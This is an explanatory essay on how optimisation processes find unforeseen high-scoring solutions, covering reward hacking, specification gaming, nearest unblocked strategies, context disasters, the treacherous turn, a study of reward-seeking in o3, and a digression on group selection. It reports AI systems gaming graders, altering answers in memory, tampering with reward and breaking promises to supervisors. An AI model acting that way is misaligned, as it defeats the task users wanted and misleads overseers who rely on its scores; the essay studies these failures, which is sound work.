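# Anticipating surprising solutions in search and optimisation

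## How a search can find solutions its designers did not expect

An optimisation process searches among options for ones that score well on some measure. In natural selection, for example, heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common. Engineers run searches on computers to design lenses, circuits and robot gaits, and companies train AI models by searching over the models' internal settings. People usually start such a process because they do not know the best answer, so some of the results are ones they never thought of. Some of these are discoveries, while others score highly without doing what the designers wanted. Such results matter to engineers in general, and particularly to AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, because designers can write rules only against behaviour that somebody has thought of.

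### The parts of a search

A search has three parts: an objective, which is the measure used to score options; an option set, which contains the options under consideration; and a procedure that generates options from the set, scores them and keeps some. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a mathematical paper on search algorithms in general, calls these the objective function, the search space and the search algorithm. It also gives "fitness function" and "cost function" as other names for the objective.

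In the broad sense, an optimiser is any process with these parts, whether or not it has a mind. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that search internally and hold an explicit representation of their objective. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it runs no search itself; its designer did the searching. The broad sense includes natural selection, which stores no objective but still selects organisms, to a first approximation, for how well they pass on their genes.

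*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional office-cleaning robot that earns reward when there is no mess around it, and so might cover the mess or disable its own vision. An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose that twenty pieces of litter lie on the floor, and that the robot gets one point for each piece its camera does not detect at the end of an hour.

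| What the robot does | Points | Pieces of litter in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the pieces one at a time | 12 | 12 |
| Sweeps them into a dustpan and empties it | 17 | 17 |
| Pushes them under the rug | 19 | 0 |
| Covers its camera | 20 | 0 |

A designer who has considered only picking up and sweeping will predict that the robot sweeps, which is correct as long as the robot can do nothing else. If someone fits a brush that can lift the edge of the rug, sweeping under the rug wins with 19 points. If the robot also has an arm long enough to reach its own camera, covering the camera wins. The objective has not changed, but the robot now has four options and the designer has considered only two of them.

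The objective matters just as much. If the points depend on the weight of the bin's contents, sweeping scores higher than the other three options in the table. But the table doesn't include throwing away the staplers, which will score higher still if the robot can reach the desks.

Real searches have far too many options to list in a table, and the procedure reaches only some of them. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, distinguishes the best option a run visited, the best it could have reached, and the best that exists. What a system can reach depends on how it generates candidates, on the verifier that checks them, and on its tools, memory and computing budget. Shu tested several search procedures on problems with only 101 options each, so that the true best was known. Searches confined to the region around their starting point reached the part of the range containing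 the best option in about 21% of trials, and step-by-step improvement within that region did hardly better than random guessing within it. Random sampling from the whole range reached that part in 99% of trials. A forecast of what a search will return therefore has to account for what the search can reach, and a new tool or a bigger budget can make the forecast wrong.

There is also reason to expect strong searches to find solutions that nobody listed in advance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes measuring an optimiser by the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The stronger the search, the smaller this fraction, and a person's list of ideas, drawn from habit and experience, may well include nothing from so small a set.

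### How evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning search

An evolutionary algorithm copies natural selection in software. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) divides each generation into four steps: choose parents from the current candidates, produce offspring by altering a parent (mutation) or combining parents (crossover), score the offspring, and select the next population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, gives the example of a walking robot. The researcher scores each candidate controller by the distance the robot covers before it falls, and breeds from the highest-scoring ones. Because the score depends only on that distance, a controller that covers it without walking is just as likely to be selected.

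In many recent systems a large language model writes the offspring. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) explains that random changes take almost no compute, so classical algorithms could run millions of evaluations, whereas calls to a language model take so much that populations often shrink to dozens or low hundreds. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model steers programs towards the standard forms that dominate its training data, which would narrow the option set even where nobody has set a limit. But a language model can also make large, coherent edits that random mutation would almost never produce. It seems safer to expect different surprises than to expect fewer.

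Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2020 collection, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation. Early attempts are more or less random. Actions that happened to precede a reward become a little more probable, and the next attempts start from the adjusted policy. After many rounds, the policy can be very different from anything a person demonstrated. David Silver, one of the researchers behind the Go program AlphaGo, describes this as a stacking of "micro discoveries", millions of times over.

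Developers now train language models in this way on mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the result of the check is the reward. The checker is called a verifier, a term for any program, model or person that decides whether an attempt earns reward. For a programming task, the verifier might run a set of tests.

A program can pass its tests without being correct. A proxy is an objective that stands in for what the designer wants but can differ from it, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes verifiers as imperfect proxies for correctness. A loophole is a way to earn reward from the verifier without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is earning reward through a loophole, as the robot does when it pushes litter under the rug. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a higher reward means improvement at the task only where the verifier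 judges correctly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

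In words, a change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the real result worse. Suppose the true reward in the office is the amount of litter in the bin. Switching from sweeping to putting litter under the rug then raises the proxy from 17 to 19 and lowers the true reward from 17 to 0. No such pair exists among the designer's own options, which are only picking up and sweeping, so the proxy becomes hackable once the options include the rug.

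It is hard to tell by eye which proxies are sound. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. They show that if every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it ranks nothing above anything else. For any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable pair of proxy and true reward in which neither is constant. The definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if any improvement in it could do damage, and a real training run may never reach that improvement.

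When a training run finds an unintended solution, the reward keeps rising, so the reward curve gives no warning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared this reward with true performance on tasks that have an exact verifier, which most developers lack. The experimenters built seven flawed versions of the verifier and trained a small language model against each, while also scoring every attempt with the exact one. With one of the flawed verifiers, the model got less true reward than it did when trained on the exact verifier, in every repetition of the experiment.

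### Three meanings of "surprising"

A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though that person can read every instruction. Lehman and colleagues explain this by citing a well-known result in computer science that for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations based on intuition, experience or theory. Surprise in this sense depends on the observer, whose expectations can fail in more than one way. Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers, distinguished three ways in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), and her distinctions apply quite well to searches.

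An outcome may be surprising because it was thought improbable. In 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Go players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Everyone could see that the move was legal, but experts would have ranked it among the least likely.

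A person may leave an outcome off their list of possibilities even though it fits the rules they had in mind. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to turn the block upside down instead. The designers had probably overlooked this outcome rather than judged it unlikely. The assumptions that fail in such cases are often details that, in the paper's words, "simply never occurred to the designer".

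Designers may also consider an outcome and rule it out. One team in Lehman and colleagues' collection searched for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot at every possible level of contact between each foot and the ground. They included the case in which no foot ever touches the ground, which they thought was impossible to solve because they assumed that walking requires feet. The simulation did not enforce that assumption, and the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

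These failures call for different repairs. A forecaster who thought an option improbable can assign it a higher probability. If the forecaster never listed the option, somebody has to think of it before it can be given a probability. A forecaster who thought it impossible has to find the false premise in an argument that looked sound. All of these failures look avoidable afterwards, and Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. A surprising solution is a high-scoring option that the designers did not foresee, for any of these reasons.

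### Welcome and harmful surprises

That definition covers both good and bad solutions. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the upturned Lego block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say they have no objective way to tell the two types apart. Dharna and colleagues also write that optimisation does not distinguish an insight from a loophole. This is because selection depends only on the score. AlphaGo's objective was to win, which was also what its makers wanted, so a strange move that won was welcome. The height of a block's bottom face matches "stacked" less closely, and the search found that turning the block over raised that face without stacking the block.

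The same system can produce both useful discoveries and programs that exploit flaws in how they are graded. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built to look for mathematical results, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator grades them. The system led to the largest improvement in twenty years in the known lower bound for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that it also produced programs that returned numbers of a type the grader could not handle properly, and one that altered the correct answer in the computer's memory to make it easier to match.

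Ruling out everything unfamiliar would also rule out good solutions such as the cap set result. Krakovna and colleagues note that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to it that a poorer algorithm would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer intended. A proxy that has worked well for years can therefore fail when the search improves.

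To benefit from a search's unexpected discoveries without being harmed by them, people have to consider options nobody has listed yet. Why do they miss high-scoring options, even when they wrote the objective themselves? How well can they predict a search's results before running it, and which methods help? If they will still fail to predict some solutions, what can safety depend on?

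## When the best-scoring option is one nobody considered

The covered camera in the office example is an unforeseen maximum, an option that the designer didn't consider, that scores higher than the one they expected, and that they would reject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, came up with the idea. He is the main author of *Unforeseen maximum*, an undated entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The entry breaks the designer's mistake into steps.

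### The mistake, step by step

Let $U$ be the objective and $V$ be how good an outcome is by the designer's own values. The designer's option set is $\Pi_N$ and the optimiser's is $\Pi_M$. Each option $\pi$ is a policy, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is its average score.

1. The designer goes through $\Pi_N$ and finds that one option, $\pi_1$, has the highest expected score:

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_1$$

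"Argmax" means "the option with the highest value of". The designer concludes that a system built to maximise $U$ will probably do $\pi_1$.

2. The designer also expects $\pi_1$ to do good:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1] > \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The designer expects a better outcome if the system does $\pi_1$ than they would expect without knowing what it will do, so building the system looks like a good idea.

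3. The optimiser's set $\Pi_M$ contains $\pi_1$, but it also contains an option $\pi_0$ that the designer never considered. That option scores highest of all and is far worse by the designer's values:

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

In the office example, $\pi_1$ is sweeping and $\pi_0$ is covering the camera. The designer has scored every option on the list correctly, but mistakenly assumes that the best of them is the best option the robot has.

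The mistake does harm only when all of these conditions hold. If $\Pi_M$ had contained nothing that outscored $\pi_1$, the prediction would have come true. If $\pi_0$ had also been good by the designer's values, it would have been a welcome surprise, like AlphaGo's Move 37. Adding options cannot lower the highest available score, because the old best option remains, but it can lower $V$ by any amount.

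We can't tell from the formulas how often this happens. Yudkowsky expects it to be common when a powerful system has a simple objective, because he thinks human values are too complicated for a short formula to capture. He compares hoping that the option that scores highest on a simple $U$ will also score highest on $V$ to hoping to find a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to the text of *Hamlet*. This is much less of a worry where a short formula does capture what people want, as in Go.

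### The proposal to reward compression

Yudkowsky's main example is a talk that Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral objective for an AI system was the gain over time in how far it could compress its sensory data, which means finding a shorter description of the data. For example, a record of the paths of a thousand falling stones takes far less space if it stores the law of gravity and the starting points instead of every position. Discovering the law produces a large gain in compression, so the objective seems to reward science. Schmidhuber thought it would also reward making art and beautiful objects.

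In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the system could score higher by building a device that picks a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a long string of ones or zeros, shows the system the encrypted string and then reveals the key.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would score so well. Suppose the device encrypts a string of a million ones. Without the key, the result looks like noise, so the system needs about a million bits to store it. Once the key appears, the system can instead store the key, a decryption program and the instruction "a million ones", which might take 20,000 bits altogether. The system gains about 980,000 bits and can have the device start again with a new key straight away. The device has to choose the key, because a system that already knew it could compress the string from the start and would gain nothing. Scientific discovery would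 soon yield smaller total gains than this, since a physical law shortens the records only once and the next law may take years to find.

In the terms above, "do art and science" is $\pi_1$ and the encryption device is $\pi_0$. The account is Yudkowsky's own and concerns a proposal, so it is not evidence that a real system would find the trick. It does show an expert publicly recommending an objective without noticing an option that beats the intended one. Another person found that option in the same session, so people could have foreseen this maximum. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber missed it partly because it was less attractive than art and science, but that psychological claim needs its own evidence.

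### Why the missed option tends to be extreme

Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A system that has a quantity $M$ of matter and uses $m$ for each face can make $M/m$ faces. The score depends on the number of faces and not their size, so it rises as $m$ falls, and the best-scoring size is the smallest one that still counts as a smile.

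Yudkowsky calls this tendency edge instantiation, because the winning option lies at an edge of the option set. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Any resources the system uses on an unscored feature could have gone to a scored one. Maximising human safety, for example, would drive human freedom to zero. Vague instructions alone would not produce this pattern. If "smile" covered many things and the system picked one at random, the result might be unexpected, but it would not tend towards the smallest possible face.

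An extreme plan can still score best when the objective is capped. In Arbital's example, a system has to fill a cauldron. If the score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the system floods the workshop. Suppose instead that the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might succeed 99.9% of the time, for an expected score of 0.999. Building extra machines that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or somebody removes water, might raise the expected score to 0.9999.

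The designer could go further and have the system accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop passes that test too. A single component that ranks the acceptable plans by something else, such as how little disk space they use, can then put flooding first.

The cauldron example proves less if the score penalises effort. The extra machines improve the score by less than a thousandth, so even a small penalty for using materials would outweigh that gain, though somebody has to think of including the penalty. Some objectives also peak in the middle of a range. A heating system scored on how close a room is to 20 degrees gains nothing from making the room hotter than that. But if the score leaves out the electricity bill, the system may spend an enormous amount to keep the room at exactly 20 degrees.

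### Why forbidding an option promotes a close relative

Suppose the office robot's designers catch it covering its camera and forbid that. If the robot can turn the camera towards the ceiling instead, it still gets 20 points. Yudkowsky calls such a replacement the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imaginary AI system whose objective is human happiness. Its programmers notice each bad plan before the system carries it out and subtract 100 points for that kind of plan. Meanwhile the system becomes more capable, so new plans keep becoming available to it.

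| What the programmers penalise | The system's next plan |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list | Develop a new drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Machines forcing heroin on people | Pay humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily |
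| AI systems persuading people to use drugs | Behave helpfully, until it can alter people's brains directly |

If $U_i$ is the objective in round $i$ and $P_i$ is the new penalty, the next objective is

$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$$

The penalty applies only to the forbidden category, so every other option keeps its old score. Heroin scored well because it produces a brain state that counts as happiness under the objective, and many other things produce the same state. The next winner is often an option that differs from heroin just enough to escape the penalty.

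Arbital lists the conditions under which we should expect this. When somebody blocks one option, the search must be able to find a similar one that satisfies the same criterion. The domain must also be rich, with options too many and too irregular for us to search fully or bound with confidence. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check all the others and be sure that none is equivalent to it. Finally, the system must lack an exact definition of success. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't need to keep adding patches to define good play.

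Everyday words make it easy to underestimate how much a ban has to cover. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely irregular, and a few labelled examples aren't enough to determine its boundary. The same problem arises with an instruction such as "make people happy, but not in a bad way".

The heroin story is invented, and real cases provide only a little evidence. People and companies often respond to a new law by switching to whatever it barely permits, although Arbital concedes that people who obey laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. A comment on the blog post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cites Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after the rules were patched, Eurisko found a nearby strategy. This fits the conditions quite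 well, since a wargame's rules allow a great many possible fleets.

### Why it may appear only after testing

Experiments can miss the options a designer failed to list, because a test only shows what the system does with the options it has during the test. If the designers test the office robot before they fit the long arm, it sweeps every time. This weakens an objection that the philosopher John Danaher raised to predictions of AI catastrophe, which is that developers could test a system rigorously in a constrained environment before they release it.

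Yudkowsky uses the term context disaster for a system that works well in one setting and does harm in another. Let $\pi_{\text{test}}$ be the best-scoring option the system can find during testing, and $\pi_{\text{later}}$ the best it can find once it has more options. Count the value of never switching the system on as zero. A context disaster caused by new options then looks like this:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_{\text{test}}] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_{\text{later}}] < 0$$

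Using the system was beneficial during the test and is harmful later, although the objective is the same. This has the same structure as the unforeseen maximum, except that the options available in testing replace the options the designer thought of. Schmidhuber's confidence came from reasoning about what his objective would lead to, whereas the robot's designers are confident because they have watched it behave well.

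New options can come from equipment, such as the arm, or from a system getting better at finding plans. The second is harder to deal with, because developers can fit the arm before the test but can't easily test abilities the system doesn't have yet. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares the problem to drawing balls from a barrel. A hundred draws support a statistical guarantee about the next ball from the same barrel, but not about a ball from a different barrel. The draws may still be informative if the two barrels are similar, so testing is still quite useful.

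The entry distinguishes this case from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". In a treacherous turn, the system already expects its plans to turn out badly by its programmers' standards, and it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. A context disaster caused by new options doesn't require deception, or even any knowledge of what the programmers want.

### Do trained systems go to the maximum?

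All of these arguments assume that the system takes the best-scoring option it can find. Paul Christiano, a researcher who did early work on training AI from human feedback, questioned whether anyone would build such a system. In the comments on Arbital's entry about unblocked strategies, he wrote that a design like "maximise this, apart from these bad solutions" looked doomed, and that he expected reasonable people to be working on other designs. Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected that even the systems Christiano favoured, which act on a person's approval, would take such a maximum somewhere in their internal processes.

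In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) raises a more detailed objection about reinforcement learning, arguing that it is a mistake to assume that a system trained on reward will try to get reward. In training, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again. Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and putting it away. Later the robot might become able to work out that the button controls its training, and might even be able to reach it. But its training never strengthened a routine for seeking the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it rather than carry on tidying.

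Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show they will try to maximise it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans don't devote their lives to maximising that. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as it selects for reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

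In a related post, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner adds that a system's values guide which plans it considers. A system that values learning has no reason to look for a strange plan that only triggers its sense of learning, because that plan would lead to less learning. On this view, a trained system could have $\pi_0$ available for years and never look for it.

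Turner later limited the 2022 essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward, without planning from a model of the world. That excludes systems such as AlphaGo. As one participant points out in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a LessWrong forum discussion, AlphaGo simulates future moves and picks those that score highest on estimated chance of winning plus a bonus for exploring.

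In the same discussion, the writer gwern argues that the conclusion fails even with this limit, because a training method with no goal of its own can produce a system that pursues reward. His example is a choice between two levers. A simple network without memory learns in training that the left lever gives the reward. If somebody then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network goes on choosing left indefinitely. A network that receives its reward history as input, and trains while the levers swap from time to time, learns to track where the reward is. When the levers swap, it changes to the other one after perhaps five failures, with no further training. The example refutes the claim that such training can never produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is common, since there are only two options and tracking the reward is the whole task.

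Turner (2025) argues in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that reward hacking by language models is not decisive evidence that they seek reward. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended solution to the task, but it may not care about the reward signal itself. When Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into altering its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner has nonetheless come to think reward-seeking more likely since 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it. Turner also notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour, so it is hard to determine a model's motives by watching it work.

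Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this difficulty by changing what a model believes about its verifier, which they call the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

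| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also found an upward trend in the average over 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

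These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to reward, but they do not show a model searching for the highest-scoring option. Each copy had learned from the documents what the grader rewarded, and the two courses of action were obvious, so there was nothing to search for. Turner's own test for a true reward optimiser also requires the model to tamper with the reward signal, which it did not do.

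### What the argument shows for a weaker search

Much of the dispute is about what goes on inside the trained system. But the training run is itself a search, whatever kind of system it produces, and it reinforces any loophole that an attempt happens to hit, by exactly the mechanism that Turner describes. The unforeseen maximum also survives if we drop the maximum. For the designer's prediction to fail, the search only has to reach and keep some option $\pi'$ outside $\Pi_N$ with

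$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi'] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

One of the weakest searches in use is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in a hundred gets the top score through a loophole but is worthless to the user. The chance that at least one of the $n$ answers does this is $1 - 0.99^n$. This is 1% for one answer, about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand, even if the model isn't trying to get a high score.

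Not every flaw in an objective has this effect. If the true quality of the answers and the errors in the score follow independent bell curves, the best-scoring of a thousand answers is still better on average than the best-scoring of ten. The score overstates how good that answer is, but the user still gains from the longer search. Rare options with very large errors pose the most danger to a weak search, and a designer is least likely to have seen them.

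A weaker search does make it harder to predict a particular end state. A system rewarded for smiles may learn to tickle people and never come near making molecular smiley faces, so a designer who considers only the theoretical best will prepare for the wrong thing. It is often more accurate to predict the first high-scoring option the search is likely to find, which depends on what the model tends to do before training.

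The warning about testing also applies to weak searches, because a system may search more in use than it did in the test. If one answer in 10,000 contains the loophole, a test with 100 answers has about a 1% chance of finding it. A system that later draws 100,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is almost certain to return one with the loophole.

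## Expecting a search to prefer what people prefer

Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber missed the encryption device partly because it was unattractive. He calls the general idea behind this suspicion anthropomorphic optimism, which means predicting that an optimiser will choose what one wants it to choose, while believing that its own criterion leads there. In his essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on the website Read the Sequences, his main evidence is an old dispute among biologists about whether predators limit their own breeding.

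### Why a human list leaves things out

Yudkowsky's first premise is that the brain is itself a search process that mostly generates options its owner already ranks high. When food runs short, the members of a tribe could hop everywhere on one leg or chew off their own toes, but these ideas never occur to them. Leaving out such options saves a lot of effort, since most real problems have far too many possible solutions for anyone to go through.

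The second premise is that an option's rank is always relative to a particular process. For the tribe, a limit of one child per couple ranks high. Nobody in the tribe would even think of having as many children as possible and then eating other people's children, because that plan ranks so low. Natural selection reverses this order, because a heritable variant that makes animals breed freely and eat their neighbours' young will quickly replace one that makes them hold back.

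A person who predicts the result of a search by thinking of good solutions will come up with ones that are good by their own standards. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible solutions and the person thinks of the ten they like best. If the search ranks the solutions in an order unrelated to the person's, there is a 1% chance that its top-ranked solution is among those ten. If the two rankings agree closely, the chance may be near 100%. The person's chance of predicting the result therefore depends on how well the rankings agree, which differs from case to case.

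Yudkowsky's third premise is that people seldom give up this kind of conclusion when somebody points out the mistake behind it. A biologist who says "I would make predators restrain their breeding, so evolution will too" could drop the prediction once reminded that evolution isn't a person. Instead, people keep the conclusion and look for a reason why natural selection, by its own criterion, must produce the same result. This removes the faulty step from the argument, but the prediction is still just as wrong.

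Yudkowsky traces this habit to politics among early humans. Someone who wanted a rival executed did better by arguing that the tribe's interest required it, and people argue most persuasively for what they believe. On this account, humans evolved to sincerely believe that what they want also serves other people's goals. The habit can help when dealing with people, because arguments change what people do, but arguments have no effect on natural selection.

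The story about early politics is a guess. A trait could have evolved in many ways, and nothing guarantees that it evolved in the most plausible one, as Charles Goodnight warns in *Multilevel selection* (2005), a review of research on selection among groups. Still, people may well rationalise as Yudkowsky describes even if he is wrong about how they came to do so.

### The predators that were supposed to hold back

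Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and some other biologists believed that predators voluntarily limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky presents this belief as a model case of wishful prediction in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Read the Sequences).

The biologists had in mind a mechanism called group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it survive or multiply more than groups that don't. Barry Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, sets out Wynne-Edwards's version for students. In this version, a group of animals that strips its food supply dies out, so groups last longer if many of their members carry genes for having fewer young. Those genes can then spread through the species, even though each carrier leaves fewer offspring than it could have.

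This is possible, but restraint also benefits animals that don't practise it. When a fox has fewer cubs, more rabbits are left for every fox nearby, including foxes that breed freely and have more cubs to feed. G. C. Williams and other critics argued that an animal that breeds freely will always do better than its restrained neighbours, so once one appears in a group, its descendants take over. Groups also die out much more slowly than individuals reproduce, so those descendants have plenty of time to spread.

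Yudkowsky gives the condition under which restraint could spread anyway:

$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST}$$

Here $C$ is the number of offspring an animal loses through restraint, $B$ is the number that others gain, and $F_{ST}$ is the average relatedness between the animal and a randomly chosen neighbour that benefits. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Suppose a fox that shows restraint raises one fewer cub but leaves enough food for its neighbours to raise five more between them. Then $C/B$ is 0.2, so for restraint to evolve, the average neighbour would have to be almost as closely related to the fox as a half-sibling.

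A simulation that Yudkowsky describes shows how narrow the conditions are. In the starting version, altruists lose 3% of their fitness, and a group of only altruists is twice as fit as a group with none. Each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die.

| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Altruists and selfish animals coexist |
| Groups of 50 instead of 25 | Only selfish animals remain |
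| Cost of 6% instead of 3% | Only selfish animals remain |
| Half the benefit | Selfish animals take over completely or almost completely |

If altruism costs more than 10%, group selection works only in groups of about five.

Observation also went against the theory. Yudkowsky writes that the animals in question did not restrain their breeding, and that predator and prey populations crash all the time. Goodnight, who defends group selection in general, counts Wynne-Edwards's use of it among the idea's "dismal failures".

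Group selection can matter in nature when groups are small enough. Sinervo gives the example of the t-allele, a gene variant in mice. A male with one copy passes it on in 85–95% of his sperm instead of half, so it spreads quickly, but a male with two copies is sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should reach a frequency of 70%, but its actual frequency was 36%. Mice live in small groups that usually have two males. When both are sterile, the group dies out, which removes its t-alleles from the population.

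Yudkowsky bases his charge of optimism on the order in which the biologists reasoned. He thinks they started from an attractive picture of predators and prey in balance, looked for a mechanism that would produce it, and stopped when they found group selection, without asking what else it might produce. He cites no letters or drafts to show that they reasoned in this order, and a wrong theory about predators isn't enough to show optimism, since scientists propose wrong theories for many reasons. But we can check whether group selection favours restraint when somebody makes it strong enough.

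### What Wade's beetles did

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory, using red flour beetles. Breeders normally choose individual animals as parents, but Wade chose whole populations. The populations with the most adults founded the next generation in one treatment, and those with the fewest did so in another. In a control series, selection acted only among individuals.

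Goodnight later used the same approach on a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants. To select groups for large leaves, Goodnight kept the three populations with the largest average leaf area, and each of them founded three new ones.

Wade's treatment for small populations selected for low numbers without specifying how the beetles should achieve them. According to Yudkowsky, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae", which he considers "massively obvious in retrospect". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, looked for this result in the 1976 paper that Yudkowsky cites and did not find it. In Wade's table, adults from the small-population treatment ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults from the control populations, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-population treatment.

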